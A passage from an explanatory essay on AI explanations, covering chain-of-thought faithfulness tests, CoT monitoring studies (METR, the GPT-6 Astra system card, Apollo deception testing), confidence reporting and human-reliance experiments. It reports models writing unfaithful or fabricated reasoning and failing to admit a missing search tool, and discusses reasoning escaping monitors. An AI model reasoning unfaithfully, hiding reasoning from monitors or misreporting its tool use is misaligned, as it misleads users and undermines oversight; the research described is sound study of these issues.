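One reason the text may not matter is that the answer already exists before the model starts writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activations of five small models just before they began to write. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final yes-or-no answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logic problems, where writing helped accuracy most, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88.

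The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and sometimes the text contained made-up facts that supported the new answer. In one case, the model was judging a sentence about sport and wrote in its reasoning that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. A reader who didn't follow sport would have found that argument plausible.

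Cox and colleagues point out that when a model ignores a planted mistake and gives the answer it had already reached, its reasoning is unfaithful, but it is probably doing what its users want.

Larger commercial models, too, often give the same answer after a step of their reasoning is deleted. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive, the answer changed 88.3% of the time for o4-mini and 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6's answer changed less than 2% of the time.

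Basu and Chakraborty call much of this reasoning decorative, but the test can't fully support that word. Deleting the plastic bag from the invented street also changed nothing, because the reflection took its place. Similarly, a review with three complaints is still negative after one is removed. In Basu and Chakraborty's own results, Kimi-K2.5 needed its written reasoning, which raised its accuracy on mathematics by 94 percentage points, yet removing any one step changed only about 1% of its answers.

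Wang and colleagues looked for the connection inside five small models. With a sparse autoencoder, they identified the internal patterns that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing its reasoning. There was a lot of overlap. But when the overlap was above the median, the chance that the shared patterns strongly affected the answer was only 8% higher than usual in relative terms. To measure the effect itself, the researchers removed the shared patterns and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell:

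Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer with the shared patterns removed).

Some patterns that mattered by this measure never appeared in the written reasoning.

### Informative without being faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that these tests are too strict for most safety purposes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. There is no reason to expect a model to write down a hint it can use without any working, but when it needs several steps to work something out, it needs the scratchpad, and the steps should be visible there.

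To test whether models' explanations are true to what they did, METR gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plainly stated answer to an invented email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning may have neither shown those steps nor mentioned the clue.

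That count uses a looser standard than the hint test. Reasoning passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because otherwise Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

A second model then read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the first model had, including most of those where the reasoning was unfaithful, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. The detector would be less useful for rare behaviour. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 honest runs, so only about one in five flagged runs would have used a clue.

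METR's argument also depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning, and that has grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. With written reasoning switched off, Astra can do many tasks that its predecessors could not. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long. Some misbehaviour that once required written reasoning may therefore no longer leave a written trace. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so METR's point may still hold for tasks that are too hard to do without written reasoning.

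### Stated confidence

A statement such as "I'm 90% sure" is also an explanation, because it answers the question of how sure the system is. Unlike a chain of thought, it is easy to test from outside the system. A fleet operator can take 300 stops for which the software reported debris with 67% confidence and check whether about 200 of them involved debris.

Software that is right 80% of the time could pass this test by always reporting 80% confidence, but that constant report would help its user no more than the overall figure helped the random follower.

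When a language model gives an answer, it expresses confidence, because it could have responded "I don't know" instead. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. A user who reads such a message may mistake a guess for something the model looked up. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this acknowledgment about ten times as often as Astra.

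Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first also gives 18 wrong answers and leaves the other 12 questions unanswered, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. The second gives only one wrong answer and leaves 29 questions unanswered, for an error rate of one in 71. A user would have to trust a confident sentence from the first model much less than the same sentence from the second.

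OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. This does not show that Astra guesses less, because a model that knows more will make fewer errors even if it still guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

### Who can check an explanation

| Explanation type | How to check it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
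| Event log | Compare it with an independent recording, such as a street camera's | Investigator |
| Planner's record, model reconciliation | Change the stated belief or rule and plan again | Anyone with the planner, usually the developer |
| Feature attribution | Remove the inputs with the largest shares and run the network again | Anyone who can run the network |
| Counterfactual, sufficient and necessary causes | Make the stated change and repeat the drive | Anyone with the software and a simulator |
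| Similar past cases | Look at the cases and their outcomes | Operator with the archive |
| Confidence and familiarity scores | Compare them with outcomes over many cases | Fleet operator, or a regulator with its data |
| Written rationale, chain of thought | Plant hints, plant errors, delete steps | Anyone who can query the model and read its full reasoning |
| Internal features | Remove the pattern and run the network again | Developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |

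Counterfactuals are the easiest to check because each one predicts what would happen in a single run. If the software reports that the car would have driven on with the plate half a metre further to the left, an engineer can move the plate in the simulator and see whether the car drives on. The result is certain only for the simulated street.

Chains of thought are among the hardest explanations to check. The hint test measures how often they are faithful over thousands of questions, but even if the rate were 90%, the supervisor could not tell from it whether the message on the screen is one of the other 10%. An engineer could check the explanation for that one stop by editing the text and running the model again, but probably not in the time the supervisor has.

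Passengers can check almost none of this themselves. They have to rely on someone else's tests of the explanations, as they do for the car's safety record, and outside testers can run those tests only if the developer lets them. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for two days before the release. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it compared some of Astra's results with those of the older GPT-5.5.

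## How much could an explanation help in the best case?

An explanation can report exactly what caused a stop without changing the supervisor's decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much better people could do at a specific task with it than without it. Using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, researchers can calculate an upper limit on that improvement before they test the explanation on anyone.

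### The task, the signal and two benchmarks

A *decision task* consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a person can choose, a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probabilities that connect the states with what the person sees. The *signal*, *V*, is everything the person sees before acting, which may include the system's inputs, its output and an explanation.

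The *rational benchmark* is the average payoff of an ideal user who knows all the probabilities, draws the right conclusions from the signal and always picks the best action:

*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ].

The *baseline* is what the same user gets without a signal, when one action has to serve for every case:

*R*(∅) = maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

The *value of information* is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

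Suppose that after each unexplained stop the braking car proposes a move, such as steering round the object, and that 90% of its proposals are right. The supervisor can accept the proposal or check it by hand on the live cameras. Accepting scores 1 if the proposal is right and −5 if it is wrong. Checking scores 0.3 either way, because it prevents the harm but holds up traffic. Without a signal of which proposals are right, the baseline is the average score from accepting them all, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, since checking them all averages only 0.30.

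Now the car gets a warning flag, which might come on when a familiarity score is low. Out of 1,000 proposals, it marks 200, including 80 of the 100 that are wrong.

| | Share of cases | Proposal right | Average if accepted | Average if checked | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 60% | −1.40 | 0.30 | Check |
| Not flagged | 80% | 97.5% | 0.85 | 0.30 | Accept |

Choosing the better action in each row gives 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.74, a gain of 0.34 from the flag. A supervisor who always knew whether the proposal was right would get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, a gain of 0.53. The flag provides almost two thirds of that gain even though most of its warnings are false alarms.

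An explanation that looks the same for right and wrong proposals doesn't help the supervisor decide. Each proposal still has a 90% chance of being right, so the supervisor accepts everything and averages 0.40. The obstacle score has this problem if it is just as high for false alarms as for real dangers.

### Information that changes no decision

With these payoffs, accepting is the better choice whenever the proposal has more than about an 88.3% chance of being right. A different signal might accurately identify one sixth of the proposals as 95% likely to be right and leave the rest at 89%. Both figures are above 88.3%, so the supervisor would still accept every proposal and gain nothing from the signal.

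If the value of checking were 0.5 instead, the dividing line would move to 91.7%. The supervisor would check by default and accept only the 95% group, which would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.53. The same signal would now have a small value, although its information hasn't changed.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives the general rule, with a computer-checked proof. The value of a signal equals the average loss from sticking to the original action after seeing the signal. The flag appears in 20% of cases, and accepting a flagged proposal instead of checking it loses 1.70, so the flag's value is again 0.34.

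They also measured how much this matters in practice, with a radiologist's opinion as the signal. Five radiologists and a neural network judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling it out counted equally, the X-rays on which a radiologist's opinion added most to the network's prediction also tended to be those on which it added most to the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When correctly ruling out a condition counted five times as much as correctly finding it, the link disappeared. Under that weighting, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 97% of the tenth of cases where radiologist and network disagreed most, compared with 11% under equal weighting.

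A designer therefore can't calculate an explanation's value without knowing how serious mistakes are. If people disagree about that, Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of dividing lines and reporting the lowest value.

### Why an ideal user gains nothing

Many explanations are calculations on a system's inputs and output. Write *x* for the inputs, *ŷ* for the output and *z* for the explanation that the software computes from them. Hullman and colleagues prove that, for an ideal user who already has *x* and *ŷ*,

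*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation can't lower this user's average payoff, because the user is free to ignore it. It can't raise the average either. The ideal user could run the same calculation on *x* and *ŷ*, and so knows what *z* will be before seeing it. News that one could already predict with certainty leaves every probability where it was:

*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).

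With the same probabilities, the best action is the same in every case, and so is the average payoff.

The published proof relies on a theorem from the early 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more useful to an ideal user, whatever the decision. This also applies to methods that use random sampling, such as estimated Shapley values, because the random numbers are unrelated to what is on the road.

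The same argument applies to the AI system's output, which is calculated from the inputs, so an ideal user who has all the inputs doesn't need it either. Even a pedestrian detector would be useless to this ideal user, who is therefore clearly very different from a remote supervisor.

The result is still useful for setting an upper limit on how much an explanation can help. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that, for explanations of this kind, the limit depends on the task rather than the explanation method. A better heat map may help people get closer to the limit but can't raise it.

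### Why real users can gain

The supervisor often doesn't see the sensor data. If the screen shows only the car's proposal, an explanation can add information from the radar and cameras, which would help even an ideal user who sees only what the supervisor sees. This is why the flag was worth 0.34, though it would be worth nothing to an ideal user who already had the car's full sensor data.

Real users also don't know the system's error pattern. The ideal user knows how often the car is right for every possible combination of inputs, while a supervisor may know one average for the whole fleet. Hullman and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect user:

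- A *misinformed* user works from a blurred version of the inputs. An explanation helps if the answer is easier to read from it than from the inputs themselves.
- A *misoptimizing* user has the right beliefs but chooses actions erratically, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help this user judge how likely the system is to be right, and so how far to lean on it.
- An *uninformed* user doesn't know how inputs, outputs and outcomes go together. This user has no basis for judging a heat map and needs something more direct, such as the probability that the output is correct.

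A passenger on a first ride resembles the uninformed user, so a heat map may not help them much.

Even users who have all the inputs can't extract everything from them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In theory, it contains everything the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. For anyone else, it contains almost nothing usable until somebody decodes it. They define usable information as

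*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H* is the lowest average prediction error that a person can reach with the methods actually open to them, first without *X* and then with it. By this measure, processing can create information. An explanation that turns raw radar data into "large metal object, flat on the road" could do the same for a supervisor. Readers in an experiment by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, had the complete text in front of them, yet explanations trained on human decisions still helped them tell whether an AI had written it.

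Researchers disagree about what an explanation must do to help such users. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify that the output is correct, which most tasks don't easily allow. Hullman and colleagues reply that even a message that never changes can improve decisions, for instance by warning people that a system is unreliable and that they should use what they know themselves. The supervisor example supports this reply. A supervisor who doesn't know that 90% of proposals are right might check everything and average 0.30. Learning the figure raises that average to 0.40 without verifying any single proposal. The flag doesn't verify proposals either, since 60% of those it marks are right. But once the supervisor knows the 90% figure, only a signal that separates better proposals from worse ones can help further,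 and to that extent Fok and Weld are right.

### The biopsy example

Hullman and colleagues apply their method to a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering it is worth 0.5. The doctor sees a chest X-ray, a neural network's risk score and an explanation of that score.

An ideal doctor who used all the information in the X-ray could gain about 0.12 over the baseline, an improvement of roughly 25%. An explanation could help a doctor who starts from the baseline gain at most that much, and a particular explanation may help much less.

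To compare explanations, the researchers split the total into two parts:

*R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) = [ *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅) ] + [ *R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*) ].

The first bracket is what the explanation would be worth to an ideal user who saw nothing else. The second is the value remaining in the image that the explanation could help the user extract. Example-based explanations showed the most similar case with the same prediction and the most similar case with the opposite prediction. On their own, they carried more information than LIME or SHAP did. This is modest support for showing the supervisor similar past stops, though reading chest X-rays is very different from supervising an autonomous system on a street.

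The biopsy is a stand-in, as the "disease" was a heart problem that the researchers identified from blood tests. The figure of 0.12 is an estimate. Because every X-ray is different, software that estimated the ideal doctor's choices from the raw images could memorise the right answer for each one. The researchers therefore grouped similar images, and accepted a grouping only if the payoff fell by less than 0.01 on data held back for testing. Grouping discards detail, so the true ceiling may be higher.

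### What people already know

An explanation can't improve a decision by pointing out something the person has already taken into account. Hullman and colleagues allow for this by collecting people's decisions without the explanation, *A*, and calculating how well an ideal user could do with those decisions as the only signal. The *human-complementary value* is the gain from adding everything in the inputs:

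*R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*).

An explanation could by itself add *R*(*A*, *Z*) − *R*(*A*). If the flag comes on only in fog, and the supervisor already checks every proposal made in fog, they get 0.74 without the flag. The flag's value over the baseline is still 0.34, but its human-complementary value is zero.

In the biopsy example, the human-complementary value of the image was also about 0.12, but no explanation added much by itself to the human decisions. Those decisions came from a rule that the researchers applied to radiologists' written reports, so the result is weak evidence about what practising doctors would gain.

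People may also know things the system doesn't, for example if the supervisor has heard about the trench under the steel plate. The ceiling is then higher than *R*(*X*), and the researchers recalculate it with the human decisions included.

Two equally accurate systems can differ in how much they add to what people know. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two models that predicted house prices about equally well. One used two features disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and its human-complementary value was about 1.8 times as high as the other's. The researchers then changed SHAP to highlight the features behind the information that people lacked, which improved people's estimates more than ordinary SHAP did. They had designed the task so that the model would have information people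 didn't, so the gain may be smaller where people and the model share more information.

### What people do with it

The *behavioural value* is the average payoff of real people with the explanation minus their average without it. Measuring it requires a randomised experiment, and the other two values help interpret the result. Suppose a supervisor who used to accept everything now checks only half of the flagged proposals, chosen at random. The supervisor's average payoff is 0.57, so the flag's behavioural value is 0.17, half of what it could be.

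*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such a shortfall into two kinds of loss. *Reliance loss* comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations. The supervisor who checks half the flagged proposals loses 0.17 this way, because they accept 90% of all proposals and an ideal user would accept 80%. *Discrimination loss* comes from accepting the wrong ones. A supervisor who ignores the flag and checks 20% of all proposals at random accepts the right number but averages only 0.38, and their whole loss of 0.36 is discrimination loss. The first supervisor may need only a firm instruction to check every flagged proposal, while the second needs to learn what the flag means.

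A large behavioural value can also be misleading. A supervisor who used to check everything and now uses the flag perfectly goes from 0.30 to 0.74, a gain of 0.44, which is 0.10 more than the flag is worth to an ideal user. The supervisor could have gained that 0.10 without the flag, by learning that 90% of proposals are right. Hullman and colleagues regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task.

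Experiments can also go wrong if participants and researchers score mistakes differently. A participant who believes that accepting a wrong proposal scores 0 should accept even the flagged ones, because accepting them would then score 0.6 on average, compared with 0.3 for checking. A researcher who scores accepting a wrong proposal at −5 would record this sensible choice as over-reliance. Hullman warns that many user studies have this flaw, because they don't tell participants how the researchers will score their decisions.

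The ceilings can also explain disappointing experiments. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed a study in which explanations had hardly helped people judge whether product reviews were positive. Nearly all of the explanations had a human-complementary value close to zero, so they could add little. In another test, simulated users tried to detect whether a language model had learned from toxic comments, using patterns found by a sparse autoencoder. The three most important patterns contained almost all the information available, but they improved the simulated users' accuracy by only two percentage points. A language model simulated the users, so the test doesn't show how well human auditors would do.

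Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* therefore recommends calculating the value of the information first and the human-complementary value second, and running an experiment only if both are high. For the braking car, a fleet operator could start with records of past proposals, their outcomes and what supervisors decided unaided. If the supervisors already averaged 0.70, no explanation could add more than 0.23.

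## Do explanations lead people to rely on systems more appropriately?

Researchers developed many explanation methods on the assumption that people would trust a system more once they knew its reasons. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a dozen papers that state this assumption outright, then lists experiments that contradicted it. Kizilcec and colleagues found that too much information eroded people's trust. Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either made no difference to trust or lowered it.

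This might happen for several reasons. A person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. If the explanation reveals a fault, trust ought to fall. Suppose the braking car's explanation shows that the car mistakes reflections in puddles for solid objects. The supervisor should then trust it less on wet evenings, and a study that counted lower trust as a failure would reject a very useful explanation.

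### Explanations and trust across many studies

Kästner and colleagues suggested a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) has since reported one. It kept 90 studies from 1,305 search results and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.196 squared is 0.038).

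The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis estimate that the true correlation has a variance of 0.009 across studies, or a standard deviation of just under 0.1. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38, so explainability and trust are almost unrelated in some settings.

Even the average warrants some caution. The paper describes excluding studies without the necessary statistics, but it also lists 30 of the 90 as having measured trust through interviews and observation. The correlation also doesn't establish causation, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably.

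Even a correlation close to 1 would not show that explanations improve reliance, because trust that rises equally for good and bad systems is no better calibrated than before. The experiment with the bottle-opening robot has the same limitation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at performance instead, in a large meta-analysis of experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. They found that explanations did not significantly improve it. Because this result is an average, some explanations may help while others do harm. Telling them apart requires experiments that record what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong.

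### Explanations make wrong answers convincing too

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no style questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers call the supporting details an explanation. These details give reasons to accept the answer, but need not reflect how a language model arrived at it.

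| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct final answers | Correct if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The two columns on agreement are results from the experiment, and the other two follow by arithmetic. If Theta is right with probability *a*, and people agree with a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones, then the share of correct final answers is

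*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they did better at separating the two. By the formula, explanations alone give better results than links alone once the chatbot, Theta, is right more than about 75% of the time. This assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, which they might not. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would do better than any group in the table.

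Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Answers with neither an explanation nor links averaged less than 3. People seem to have taken an explanation as a sign that Theta was competent, much as Jacovi and Miller feared they would with a polished interface. But a language model writes fluent paragraphs whether or not the answer is true, so an explanation is very weak evidence of competence.

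A few explanations revealed that the answer was wrong. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so those questions may have been easier.

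### Checking takes effort

People can easily find a contradiction if they read the text, but many don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of data, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group got no explanation. The other three got the same kind of feature attribution, shown to one group as coloured highlighting, to another as a bar chart and to the third as text.

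In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This was a harsh test, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't.

Skipping an explanation can be a sensible decision. Checking is worth the effort only if

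*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose one in ten of the car's proposals is wrong, reading the explanation reveals half of those errors, and each undetected error holds up traffic for five minutes. Reading is then worth at most 15 seconds of delay. Agreement with one's own first choice usually lowers *p*, and an explanation that looks equally good for right and wrong advice has a *q* close to zero.

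The links in the chatbot experiment had a higher *q*, but they took longer to use. Participants who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had links and ignored them. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of those who opened a link still got the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because more careful people opened links. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. The linked sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones might make wrong answers more convincing.

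Spillner and colleagues also found that text explanations changed the most minds, although they contained the same kind of information as the highlighting and the bar chart. When participants without experience of AI disagreed with the suggestion and got a text explanation, they switched to the AI's choice in 76.7% of cases where it was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. For participants with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, but they fit the same pattern as with Theta, in which a longer, more fluent explanation persuades newcomers without helping them tell good advice from bad.

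Across all versions, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one. The AI was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

### Was it a mistake to distrust the car?

Checking an explanation is much easier when the evidence is in plain view. If a car reports stopping for a cyclist when it stopped for a pedestrian, anyone watching the road can see the mistake. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people, most of them young, videos of simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person watched nine drives in three versions. The car drove identically and lawfully in every version, and the only difference was the message shown on its dashboard and read out by a synthetic voice.

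| Message | Example | Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.84 | 16% |

Participants' confidence in the driving fell by almost half, although the driving was identical. The drop may have been reasonable, even though it looks like poor calibration. Participants had seen less than half a minute of driving at a time, which is very little evidence about how a car handles rare dangers. A wrong message could be better evidence, depending on how the engineers built the car.

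Suppose one car in 100 has a fault in its perception that also makes its driving dangerous. Faulty cars give a wrong reason for 30% of their stops, and sound cars for 3%. After one wrong message, the chance that this car is faulty is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 9%.

In that case, a passenger who becomes nine times as worried is reacting correctly. But if a separate text generator writes the messages and gets 3% of them wrong whether or not the car is faulty, the chance that the car is faulty stays at 1% after a wrong message, and the passenger has learned nothing about the driving.

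Real driving models differ in the same way. In the Commit2Drive model, the planned path follows the stated decision almost every time, so "merging right" in the wrong place would be alarming. In MindDrive, when the text contradicted the path, the text was usually wrong. A passenger can't tell which kind of model is driving, and Kaufman and colleagues accept that people may be right to link the quality of the explanation to the quality of the driving. The participants' reaction was therefore reasonable, though this experiment can't show whether it was too strong. They saw the same drive with right and wrong messages, which probably made the errors stand out more than they would on a real journey.

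Participants also took account of what the errors implied. Their confidence was about half a point lower when the car would have crashed by doing what the message described than when the message gave some other wrong action. Their general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the session, so they seem to have blamed the car in the video more than the technology.

The car in the experiment never drove badly, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate, well-phrased messages would also raise confidence in a car with poor brakes or weak night vision. The findings on Theta's wrong answers suggest that they could, which would put passengers at greater risk.

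### Telling people about a model's limits

In interviews, both professionals and laypeople asked to be told where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how such information affects trust. They asked 418 people in the UK to each judge 15 predictions from a neural network that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin. Everyone saw the same panel with each photograph, showing a melanoma score, a familiarity score and a heat map made with integrated gradients.

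The groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no examples. A second saw two examples in which the network was confident, a third saw two in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin in it was the same.

Learning about this weakness raised trust. The fifth group's trust in individual predictions averaged 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67 for the group without examples. The examples alone made no reliable difference to trust, and good and bad examples had much the same effect. Perhaps people took the warning as a sign of a careful developer, which would be another case of judging competence by presentation.

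Higher trust is an improvement only if it is closer to what the network's performance warrants. To measure this calibration, the researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the network's performance, including its accuracy on the cases each person had seen. On three of the six measures, the fifth group's calibration differed significantly from that of the group without examples. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no lasting effect. The disclosure was the only information that reliably affected case-by-case trust, but the introductions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 31% for the set of cases a person saw.

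Part of that 31% may come from the arithmetic alone. If people give the same ratings to two sets of cases but one set contains more errors, the gap between rating and performance will differ even if nobody noticed a difference between the sets. Participants also gave almost identical ratings for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, so they may not have been judging three separate things.

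Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. A supervisor who tells a car to proceed and never finds out what the object was would also have little to learn from.

### Practice, feedback and quoted evidence

People who learn the outcome can get better at choosing between systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents they had picked from a pool of 16. On 1,440 occasions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end.

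The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored 77.6%. So people and AI agents together did better than either alone, unlike in the dropout study.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more switches from wrong answers to right ones. This is the most encouraging result in these studies for people who design explanations, but Gor and colleagues caution that their study can't show that citing clues caused the switches. Agents that cite clues may also be better agents, or may cite them mostly on easier questions. An observer who coded the video recordings attributed only 4.4% of the teams' revised answers to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between the agents.

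The researchers also compared the features that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted a team's choice. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best predictors that an agent was right. Teams responded more to quotation marks and to wording that resembled the question. Only evidence from the question ranked near the top in both comparisons. Players can easily check this evidence because they have just heard the question. But if developers rewarded agents for being believed, the agents could learn to add quotations even when these didn't support the answer.

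### Deciding before seeing the advice

The quiz teams and the participants in the dropout study all had to give their own answer first. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people must think before they can accept advice. Spillner and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which several such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, which may be one reason few commercial products use them.

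People who already have their own answer can see when the advice disagrees with it, and they then spend longer on the advice. But having their own answer can also make them stubborn. In the dropout study, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to abandon it. In the quiz, when one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Cognitive forcing may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

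One way to address this is to adapt the help to whether the person is currently relying on the system too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms and laypeople answer science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant, learning the correct answer after each one and then rating their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

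The researchers then made the assistant respond to these ratings:

- If trust was 4 or lower, it added a short argument for its answer.
- If trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

In the cases these rules covered, arguments for the answer reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance plus under-reliance) by 9% to 38%, and arguments against the answer reduced it by 19% to 36%. Final decisions became up to 20% more accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also helped, even without an explanation, but a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not.

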